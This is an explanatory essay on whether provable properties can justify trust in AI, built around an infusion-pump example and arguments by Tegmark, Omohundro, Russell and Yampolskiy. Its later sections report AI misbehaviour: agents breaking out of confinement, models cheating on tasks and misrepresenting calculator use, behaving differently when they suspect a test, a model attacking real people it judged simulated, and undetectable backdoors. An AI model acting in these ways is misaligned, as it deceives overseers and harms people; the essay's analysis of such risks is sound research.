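# Can Provable Properties Establish Trust in an AI System?

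## What do "provable property" and "trust" mean?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers have used it for decades on chips and on software where mistakes have serious consequences. More recently, some researchers have proposed it as the basis for trusting artificial intelligence. In the manifesto *Provably Safe Systems*, the physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy only if it has mathematically provable properties that justify trusting it.

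People use "provable" and "trustworthy" loosely in everyday speech, and much of the disagreement depends on what the two words mean. We can define both precisely using the example of a machine far simpler than any AI system.

### A pump with a limit

An infusion pump feeds fluids such as painkillers or insulin into a patient's body in controlled amounts. A trained user, often a nurse, programs the dose through the pump's software. Errors can injure or kill the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009, and software defects were among the most common problems, according to its *Infusion Pumps* page.

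Suppose the program in one pump does a single thing. It takes the dose the nurse requests and delivers the smaller of that dose and 10 units:

delivered = min(requested, 10)

A request for 4 units gets 4. A request for 400 gets 10.

An engineer who wants to know whether the pump can ever deliver more than 10 units could test a thousand requests. If all of them pass, the engineer has learned only about those thousand, which are about 1.5% of the 65,536 possible requests if the pump stores each one as a 16-bit whole number. Suppose a programmer left in a line of factory code that delivers 500 units when the request is exactly 31,337. A thousand tests picked at random would miss it about 98 times in 100.

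With so few possible requests, the engineer could try them all, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. If the dose depends on two 32-bit numbers, such as a request and a patient's weight, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

The proof is much shorter. If the request is 10 or less, the pump delivers the request, which is no more than 10. If the request is more than 10, the pump delivers 10. These two cases cover every request, so the output never exceeds 10. The proof can cover every request because it reasons from how the program works, whereas testing relies on what the program did when it was run. If the factory line were left in, the proof would fail, because the request for 31,337 would need its own case, and nobody could prove that the output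 stays within 10 in that case.

### What the proof is about

A proof shows that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement such as "the output never exceeds 10." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats a specification as the standard for whether a device is correct or malfunctioning. Without a specification, there is no definite answer to whether the device works.

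A useless machine can meet a specification. For example, a pump that never delivers anything never exceeds 10 units. To rule that out, the engineer adds a requirement that the pump deliver exactly the amount requested, for any request from 0 to 10. The program min(requested, 10) meets this requirement too. But neither requirement limits the total dose over time, so the pump still meets its specification if a nurse enters 10 units twice in five minutes and the patient receives 20.

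Specifications for more realistic pumps contain many such clauses, and people get them wrong. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports a check of whether any program could satisfy the requirements for each of six components of a generic patient-controlled pain-relief pump. One requirement, for example, gives the controller nine operating modes and requires a flow rate of zero in the first two. Five components passed, but the requirements for the sixth, which manages the infusion, included one that was subtly incorrect.

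Besides a specification, a proof needs a mathematical description of the system. The expression min(requested, 10) describes a physical pump made of a motor, a chip and some plastic tubing, and the description can fail to match the pump in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, many computers store fractions in a format that includes a special value meaning "not a number", and any test of whether that value is greater than 10 comes out false. A program that checks "is the request more than 10?" and otherwise passes the request along would send this value to the motor. The two-case proof assumed that every request is either at most 10 or more than 10, which is true of numbers but not of this special value.

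The same caution applies to work on actual devices. In *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, Jean (2025) used a verification tool to prove properties of the flow rate of the T34, a portable syringe pump common in palliative care. The proofs are about Jean's own model of the pump's behaviour, so they apply to a T34 on a ward only to the extent that the model matches the pump.

A description can also be accurate but too narrow. In April 2025, ICU Medical began recalling 1,701 of its Plum Duo pumps after internal testing found a workflow that could bypass the maximum-dose alert, according to the FDA's notice, *Class 2 Device Recall ICU Medical Plum* (2025). The notice told users to clear the program and start again if they needed to change a patient's weight or body surface area. A year later, a similar recall covered 13,613 pumps of another model, which under certain conditions might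 not warn that a dose was outside its soft limit, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026). A correct proof about min(requested, 10) does not protect against this sort of fault, because the fault is a route to the motor that skips the limit. To exclude it, an engineer would have to describe all of the pump's software and prove that no sequence of button presses gets past the limit.

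Finally, a proof has assumptions, which are everything it takes as given. The pump's proof assumes that the motor delivers the amount the program commands. The assumptions often include a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) gives the example of a pain-relief pump that must not administer medicine after a power failure. The pump is safe provided the nurse plugs it in, runs the treatment, turns it off and unplugs it, in that order. If someone knocks the plug out during treatment, the proof is still sound, but its guarantee no longer applies because the world model didn't include that event.

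A provable property is a statement about a system's behaviour that can be formally proved from a description of the system and stated assumptions.

### Checking the proof

A formal proof is a derivation from stated assumptions in which a computer can check every step. There are two main ways to get one, or something close to it. In theorem proving, people or programs derive the specification from axioms and rules that describe the system. In model checking, a program checks whether any state that the description allows breaks the specification.

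For the pump, the whole business fits in three lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs:

```
theorem dose_capped (requested : Nat) :
    min requested 10 ≤ 10 :=
  Nat.min_le_right requested 10
```

Everything before `:=` is the claim, and everything after it is the proof. The proof here just cites a library fact, that the smaller of two numbers is no bigger than the second. The word `Nat` restricts the claim to whole numbers from zero up, so the theorem doesn't cover a request for 2.5 units or a negative number of units. A reader who missed that word would believe Lean had checked a stronger claim than it did.

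A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, and its core is called the kernel. Lean's kernel is a few thousand lines long, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from Lean's developers. The small size matters because finding a proof and checking one are separate jobs. The search may involve enormous and unreliable software, including AI. That software doesn't need to be correct, as the guide *What is the kernel?* explains, because any proof it finds must still pass the kernel's check.

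All this depends on the checker being sound, which means it never accepts a proof of something false. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since one that rejected every proof would also be sound. An unsound checker might accept a "proof" that min(requested, 100) never exceeds 10. Such faults occur in real checkers, which is one reason to keep kernels small and write several independently.

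Soundness concerns whether the proof is valid. Lean's reference manual distinguishes a proof's validity from the theorem's meaning, and even its strictest checking procedure doesn't rule out that a person stated the wrong theorem.

The kernel belongs to the trusted computing base. In computer security, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as the "totality of protection mechanisms" that enforce a system's security policy. For a proved system, it is useful to define the term more widely, as everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The pump's trusted computing base includes the chip, the motor and the compiler that turned the source code into machine instructions. Calling a part "trusted" means that the guarantee fails if the part fails, and does not imply that the part is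 reliable.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost layer of an operating system). The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. On some processors, they don't need to assume that the compiler is correct, because a separate tool verifies its output. Engineers can therefore shrink the list, but seL4's developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and that people have to validate them by means other than proof. For example, the proofs don't cover a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

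### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, which requires no further attitude towards it. A nurse who starts the pump and walks off to the next patient is relying on the pump.

To trust is to accept dependence on another, and many philosophers think trust involves more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry reports Annette Baier's view that someone who trusted can be betrayed, while someone who merely relied can be disappointed. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the word to machines that people allow to act, without discussing this distinction.

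Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. A pump is trustworthy if it has the qualities that make trust in it well placed, whether or not anyone on the ward trusts it.

Justified trust is trust held for good reasons, typically good evidence. The encyclopedia distinguishes it from well-grounded trust, which is trust in something that is in fact trustworthy. Good evidence can mislead, so trust can be justified and still misplaced.

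In hospitals, people don't always trust the devices that are trustworthy. Nurses may refuse to use a new pump with an excellent design because an earlier model from the same maker hurt a patient. The new pump is trustworthy even though the nurses don't trust it. Conversely, a nurse who relied on the Plum Duo's dose alert to catch every mistake before April 2025 would have been trusting a pump that was not trustworthy in that respect. The nurse may still have had good reasons to trust it if the alert had worked every time so far.

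The phrase "in that respect" matters because people usually trust a system to do some particular thing. For AI, the list of things can be long. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, finds no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to decide. The European Commission's expert group on AI set out seven requirements. Technical robustness and safety together make up one of them, and the others include human oversight, privacy, transparency and fairness. A proof that the pump stays within its dose limit therefore establishes a safety property, but it is no evidence that the pump keeps patients' records private.

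### Two claims in one

Two claims about provable properties and trust usually appear together. The necessity claim is that an AI system without suitable provable properties is not trustworthy. The sufficiency claim is that suitable provable properties are enough to justify trust. Tegmark and Omohundro assert both in consecutive sentences. They expect malicious AGIs to find and exploit the holes where no proof of safety exists, and they say humanity can trust protected machines to carry out safe actions if there is a proof that a machine can check.

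Neither claim implies the other, and different facts would overturn them. A pump that deserved a nurse's trust without any proof behind it would refute the necessity claim but not the sufficiency claim. A pump would count against the sufficiency claim if it had a valid proof of a suitable property but nobody had good enough reason to trust it, perhaps because nobody could tell whether the proof's assumptions held on the ward. A defender of necessity has to show that testing, inspection and years of good service all fall short, separately and together. A defender of sufficiency doesn't have to show that, but does have to show that the specification captures what matters, that the assumptions hold where people use the system, and that the checker is sound.

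Both claims depend on which properties count as "suitable". Almost every program has some provable property, so if trivial ones counted, the necessity claim would rule out almost no programs. If a defender responds to every failure of a proved system by saying the property wasn't suitable, the sufficiency claim becomes true by definition. Both claims are testable only if their defenders specify the suitable properties beforehand.

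A property can be provable before anyone has proved it. If a pump runs min(requested, 10), its limit of 10 is provable even if no one has written the proof down. That might be enough to make the pump trustworthy, but a person is justified in trusting it only if they have the proof or another good reason to believe the limit holds.

Engineers often collect such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence can include proofs. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), the top-level claim is that an infusion pump gives no dose immediately after an alarm. The argument divides this claim into smaller goals, and model checking can settle one of them, about alarms for a wrong dose rate. If the necessity claim is right, a safety case cannot succeed without a suitable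 proof, whatever other evidence it contains. If the sufficiency claim is right, such a proof could replace most of the safety case, though somebody would still have to find out whether its assumptions were true.

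## What is the argument that an AI system without proofs cannot be trusted?

The case for the necessity claim begins with an imagined attack that Tegmark and Omohundro take from a report by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group asks an AGI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to synthesize the DNA, and releases the virus over a city from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that would stop the plot at every stage. The design program would not output a molecule without a proof that the molecule was safe for people. The data centre's chips would not run an uncertified AI program. The DNA synthesizer would not start, and the drones would not take off, without their own proofs.

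### Machines that demand proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. One ingredient is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or why.

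Provable contracts extend the idea to physical actions. Secure hardware checks each request against formal rules and acts only if the request complies. In an infusion pump, for example, a chip would check every requested dose before letting the motor turn.

An AGI could write both the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, too messy to verify easily, so most programs in use would not be neural networks. AI would instead discover how to do a task and then rewrite the method as ordinary code with a proof attached.

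In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months after the manifesto, Tegmark (2023) said that a proof of safety must show that the harm is impossible under the laws of physics, not just prove safety in "the weak sense of persuading some judge". A superintelligent system might persuade any judge, but it could not do what physics forbids. As with the pump, though, the harm is only impossible if the description behind the proof is right.

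### The argument in steps

Tegmark and Omohundro spread their argument over several passages. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Malicious people or AGIs will attack any system that could be used to do great harm.
2. A capable enough attacker will find any hole in the system, meaning any way to make it break its safety specification.
3. Only a proof can rule out every hole.
4. People can trust a system under attack only if they have ruled out every hole.
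5. Therefore, people cannot trust such a system if it has no proof.

The argument applies only to systems worth attacking, so it does not show that every AI system without proofs is untrustworthy. A film recommender, for example, does not need to withstand attack by a superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro accept something like this limit, since they ask for specifications in proportion to the risk and would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run AGIs.

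In 2023, claims about the attacker's skill were mostly a forecast. By September 2026, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, could point to a recent incident involving OpenAI. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he described thousands of AI agents working together for four months to get around their constraints and break out of confinement.

But even a superintelligent attacker won't find every hole. Provable contracts rely on digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Anyone who guessed the key could forge a signature, so strictly speaking, every such scheme has a hole. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and no attacker could try more than a tiny fraction of them. If people could trust only systems with no holes, they couldn't trust the infrastructure that Tegmark and Omohundro want to build.

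The argument has to assume that a capable attacker will find any hole that it is feasible to find. Tegmark and Omohundro hedge in a similar way, writing in one passage that malicious AGIs will "very likely" find the vulnerabilities and in another that powerful AGIs "may well" do so. But a premise about what is feasible or likely supports a demand for very low risk rather than zero risk, and something other than a proof might also meet that demand.

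### Does a missing proof mean there is a hole?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI system cannot be trusted without a proof of safety, using Gödel's completeness theorem (not his more famous incompleteness theorem). A model of a set of axioms describing a system is anything that fits those axioms. By the theorem, any statement that is true in every model has a proof. A safety property with no proof must therefore be false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that somebody can violate any unprovable safety property.

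The reasoning works if the axioms describe the system completely. For the pump with 16-bit requests, checking every possible request is itself a proof. If that proof fails, some request breaks the dose limit.

The argument can fail if the axioms leave something out. Suppose they describe the pump's program but not its motor. Then nobody can prove that the patient gets at most 10 units, because the axioms allow a motor that delivers double what the program commands. If the real motor is accurate, the pump has no such flaw, and the proof is impossible only because the axioms are incomplete.

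A device with 8 gigabytes of memory has so many possible states that writing out their number would take more than 20 billion digits. A proof that goes through those states one at a time may exist in principle, but nobody could write it down or check it. A much shorter proof may also exist, but the theorem doesn't help us find it.

If no proof exists and the description is complete, the system has a hole. Tegmark and Omohundro word their argument in terms of whether a proof exists, but people usually know about a particular AI system only that nobody has found one. This does not show that the system has a hole, because a proof may exist that nobody has found.

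*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) discusses a method that the computer scientist Gary Miller devised for testing whether a number is prime. To show that the method worked, Miller had to assume the extended Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved. The lack of a proof did not cause the test to give any wrong answers.

The mistake may not matter much for today's chatbots, because there is better evidence that the holes exist. Tegmark and Omohundro cite research on language models which found that a model remains open to hostile prompts if training weakens a bad behaviour without removing it. This is direct evidence against trusting that class of systems, and it does not depend on the argument from Gödel.

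### Safe, or known to be safe

Tegmark and Omohundro also make an argument that doesn't depend on the claim about holes. They distinguish a world where AGI merely turns out to be safe from one where humanity has extremely high confidence that it is safe. They grant that infrastructure could in theory be provably safe even if nobody wrote out or checked the proofs. But people in that world would have to base their decisions on beliefs and evidence, and an adversary can manipulate both. They write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof."

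I think this is the better argument, but it shows at most that people aren't justified in placing complete confidence in an unproved system. It doesn't show that the system is untrustworthy, since a pump can deserve trust before anyone has proved its limit.

Proof also constrains an adversary less than it may seem. It does have a real advantage over testing, because nobody can forge a valid proof of a false theorem if the checker is sound, whereas a clever system might behave better during a test than afterwards. But an attacker who can tamper with evidence could also swap the program after someone has checked the proof, or persuade people to accept a specification with a gap in it. People need ordinary evidence about the machine to know that it is running the proved program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-proof hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone interferes with it. This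 makes the attacker's job harder, but somebody still has to find out whether the hardware works as designed.

Their remaining argument is about the stakes. They estimate the world's yearly economic output at $105 trillion and ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. They also say that anyone who proposes a different approach to AGI safety owes a detailed explanation of how it guarantees success. It is reasonable to ask rivals for an explanation when extinction is possible. But by requiring a *guarantee*, they assume what they were supposed to establish, that nothing short of certainty is good enough.

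### A bound on the probability of harm

Eight months after the manifesto, Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors of a proposal that asks for less. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
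- The safety specification should reflect how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

One of their examples is DNA synthesis. An AI system screens orders to detect sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification defines which sequences the system must reject. For each sequence it accepts, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. In the manifesto's version, the synthesizer cannot operate without a proof of safety.

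The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, but it doesn't have to be. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, and automated searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour are at levels 4 and 5. At level 9, the verifier produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability is never higher than the bound. A formal proof that failure cannot happen is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check.

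They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Their formal definition is looser because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", such as a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Such a guarantee provides very little assurance about how the system will behave next year.

The authors also give a simple formula for what happens when the world model might be wrong. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Then the system is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

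(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, then after a million steps, or just under twelve days, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%. The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model needn't lead to harm. But the bound weakens quickly, and it depends on ε, an estimate of the model's reliability that the proof doesn't provide.

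Some mathematicians and computer scientists would call such a bound a proof. Carlson recommends interactive proofs, in which a weaker party questions a stronger one until the chance of being fooled is as small as the weaker party wants. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two wallets are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the wallets behind their back, sometimes switches them, and asks the friend which is which. A friend who can't see a difference has a 50% chance of guessing right each time, and so about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

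This matters for AI because the person asking doesn't need to be as capable as the one answering. However, the method needs a property stated in a suitable mathematical form. Carlson lists this as a condition, and as of 2021 knew of no way to prove an AGI safe.

It's less clear whether Dalrymple and colleagues accept the necessity claim. They argue for "the necessity of this approach" and say that experimental tests alone are insufficient. But they also say their approach may not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee, since researchers might extract a readable version of what a neural network has learned and prove things about it directly. They recommend a portfolio that includes less demanding methods such as testing. On their view, then, a safety-critical system needs a trustworthy quantitative guarantee, and a proof of perfect safety is one way to get it.

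### The burden of proof

A regulator can ask for evidence of safety without believing that every unproved system has a flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues say that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 proposal for how a single joint AGI project might govern itself, describes what this would involve. Technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before passing each of a series of thresholds. If they couldn't, the project would stop there, even if only because nobody yet understood the system well enough to make one.

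This rule avoids the mistake about missing proofs because it makes ignorance a reason to wait without implying anything about whether the system is dangerous. But empirical evidence can also satisfy the rule, so it isn't a version of the necessity claim. Several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), although few companies have adopted them and experts dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI.

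Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, puts the burden of proof on developers and wants the proof to be mathematical. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called "provably beneficial" systems the only option, short of having no computers at all. Developers would have to prove that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Russell asks for this rather than a proof that the system is "safe", because that word is too vague and depends on context and culture. Hardware would not run any software that came without a proof.

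In the same talk, Russell imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers. In every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the regulator refuses to certify the birds until the breeders can prove that they are very probably safe. The breeders instead lobby Congress and get the rules abolished. Russell's point was that the requirement shouldn't be dropped just because the breeders chose a technology that nobody can show is safe. The analogy is a good reply to companies that call safety rules impossible to meet. But Russell also asked for "upfront proof as we do for medicines, and airplanes", and neither comes with a formal proof of safety, so "proof" in the talk sometimes means a theorem and sometimes means whatever would satisfy a regulator.

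Russell has more recently put a number on the requirement. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that Russell told a conference in Munich that developers should have to show that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold. Russell suggested that people might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, whereas some company heads acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which is 10 million times higher. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 webinar, gives Russell's limit as a risk *per year*. If the company heads mean the total risk over a decade, their figure is roughly 1% a year, which is still about a million times Russell's limit.

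For a system that takes one step per second, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues could guarantee a limit of one in 100 million per year only if the chance of the world model being wrong at any step were below about 3 in 10 million billion. It's hard to imagine how anyone could establish such a figure for a model that includes people. Russell reportedly accepts that nobody can currently do quantitative risk assessment for large language models, and suggests that training giant black boxes may be the wrong way to build AI for high-stakes uses. In a November 2026 interview, reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell again proposed a hardware safeguard, this time a security lock in every chip that users could not remove.

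Tegmark's public position has moved further. In a debate in late 2025, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he argued for banning superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, along with strong public support. Under the regulation he proposed, companies would have to quantify the risks and persuade independent experts that the harms were "small enough to be acceptable". In 2023 he had contrasted real proof with persuading a judge, but a system could pass this test by persuading the experts without a formal proof. The change isn't quite a reversal, since a company could still use a formal proof to persuade them, and even the 2023 talk ended by asking the law to require "quantitative safety bounds at least".

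Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposed the ban, objected that "you can't prove a negative". He said the US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't ask manufacturers to prove that a plane won't crash, but to show that parts such as turbine blades meet technical standards. Taken literally, "you can't prove a negative" is false, since "the output never exceeds 10" is a negative and can be proved in three lines. But Ball is right that aviation regulators don't ask for a proof that the whole plane is safe. Tegmark agreed, and replied that the government wants to know how many hours planes fly on average before something fails. By that point neither was defending the claim that trust requires a formal proof.

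### Yampolskiy's case against building it

Yampolskiy also thinks advanced AI would need a guarantee of safety, but he reaches the opposite conclusion to Tegmark and Omohundro. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. In the 2026 podcast, he compared the search for controllable superintelligence to the search for a perpetual motion machine, because control would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced it becomes and whoever attacks it. He therefore wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, but would allow narrow systems that solve particular problems.

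If the standard is that nothing may ever go wrong, Yampolskiy is probably right that no complex software will meet it. A limit like Russell's, however, allows a small risk. Yampolskiy also argues that people can't verify a system if they can't predict what it is capable of, which would count against such limits too. A tester can check that a flight-booking program never schedules a departure after the date the passenger needs to arrive, but nobody can list the equivalent checks for a system that invents new physics.

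I don't think unpredictability rules out proof in general, though. Suppose a superintelligence chooses the value of "requested" in min(requested, 10). Nobody can predict which number it will choose, but the same proof still shows that the pump's program never commands more than 10 units. Provable contracts rely on this by putting a simple, verified gate between an AI that nobody understands and the actions it requests.

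However, somebody has to write the rule for the gate. The rule for a dose of medicine is a number. Nobody knows how to write a rule for new physics, because it would have to separate harmful discoveries from harmless ones, including discoveries that no person has thought of yet.

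## Why might testing never be enough?

If people demand very low risk rather than no risk, evidence other than proof might be enough. The obvious alternative is to test the system by running it for a long time and to trust it if nothing goes wrong. The best support for the claim that proof is necessary is a short calculation of how long such a test would have to run.

### Three billion hours

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is

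e^(−λn)

Now suppose it has in fact run for n hours without failing. If λ were high, that clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the highest rate that the record leaves open is the one for which

e^(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

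An infusion pump that has run for 1,000 hours without failing could still fail as often as once every 333 hours. To show that it fails less than once per billion hours, an engineer needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If the pump fails and the engineer repairs its program, the count starts again, because the repair may have added a new fault.

Aviation regulators require that airliners have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They concluded that nobody could show in advance that complex software met such a standard. Even if engineers achieved it, they wouldn't know until the product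 had been in use for a very long time.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one such computer should expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

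Software can have a failure *rate* even though a program doesn't wear out and its response to a given input is either right or wrong. Butler and Finelli attribute the randomness of its failures to its surroundings, which supply the inputs. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a particular stream of inputs, and a different stream can give a different rate.

### Two ways to save time

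Testers normally fix the bugs they find, so they could try to predict a program's future reliability from how fast it is improving. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight computer's standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the common bugs early, and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

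The other idea is redundancy, where three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible, so redundancy seems to make testing sufficient.

But different versions of a program don't fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everybody. AI models that check one another could also share failures, especially if they learned from much the same data.

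### What is different about AI

The 3/n bound assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in real use. That is hard to arrange for a flight computer and harder for a chatbot, which accepts anything a user types. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the usual safety tests for language models cover too little, draw on a distorted selection of prompts and are easy to recognise as tests.

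In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply and have the new model write one. The method works quite well for common problems, and across several releases its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in actual use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

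Even a perfect replay would be subject to the statistical limit. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 5,000 times a day. The experiments also covered four model releases in about eight months. A clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor, so developers give up hours of experience each time they replace a model.

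Adversaries make things worse because they don't choose their inputs at random. The line of factory code described earlier runs only when the request to the pump is exactly 31,337. A random request triggers it once in 65,536 times, but an attacker who knows about the line can trigger it every time. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore almost useless for predicting the risk from attackers, which depends on how hard the bad input is to find. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes tests in which the time experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is progress, but every system tested still had some way round its safeguards.

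### When the system suspects a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In one set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), when asked, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use.

A model that acted on this ability would create a different kind of error from the one in the 3/n calculation. If a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, longer testing only tightens the bound on how often it fails *under test*. Even after three billion clean hours, developers would not know how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. They can also monitor a system in use, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

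Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, though, and the evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post whose author calls the results very tentative, describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

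In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the description was true. So a model's guess about a test's purpose may affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

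A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be dangerous in itself, because it can lead the model to harm real people it believes are simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

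Correcting for a bias requires knowing its direction and size. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has published little about either. In 43% of its audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found a link between the model's internal treatment of the situation as a test and a concrete choice the model made.

More realistic tests help because they are harder for a model to recognise. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time. It labelled OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real ones. Replaying conversations therefore removes most of the obvious clues, at least in ordinary chat. Removing them is much harder for dangerous situations that have never come up in ordinary use, which is where people most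 need to know what a system will do.

### A trigger that no test can find

A system might also contain a fault that somebody put there on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a trained model that no efficient test will find. A backdoor is a secret way to make the model give an answer the attacker chooses. "Efficient" is meant in the cryptographic sense, that the test finishes in a practical amount of time.

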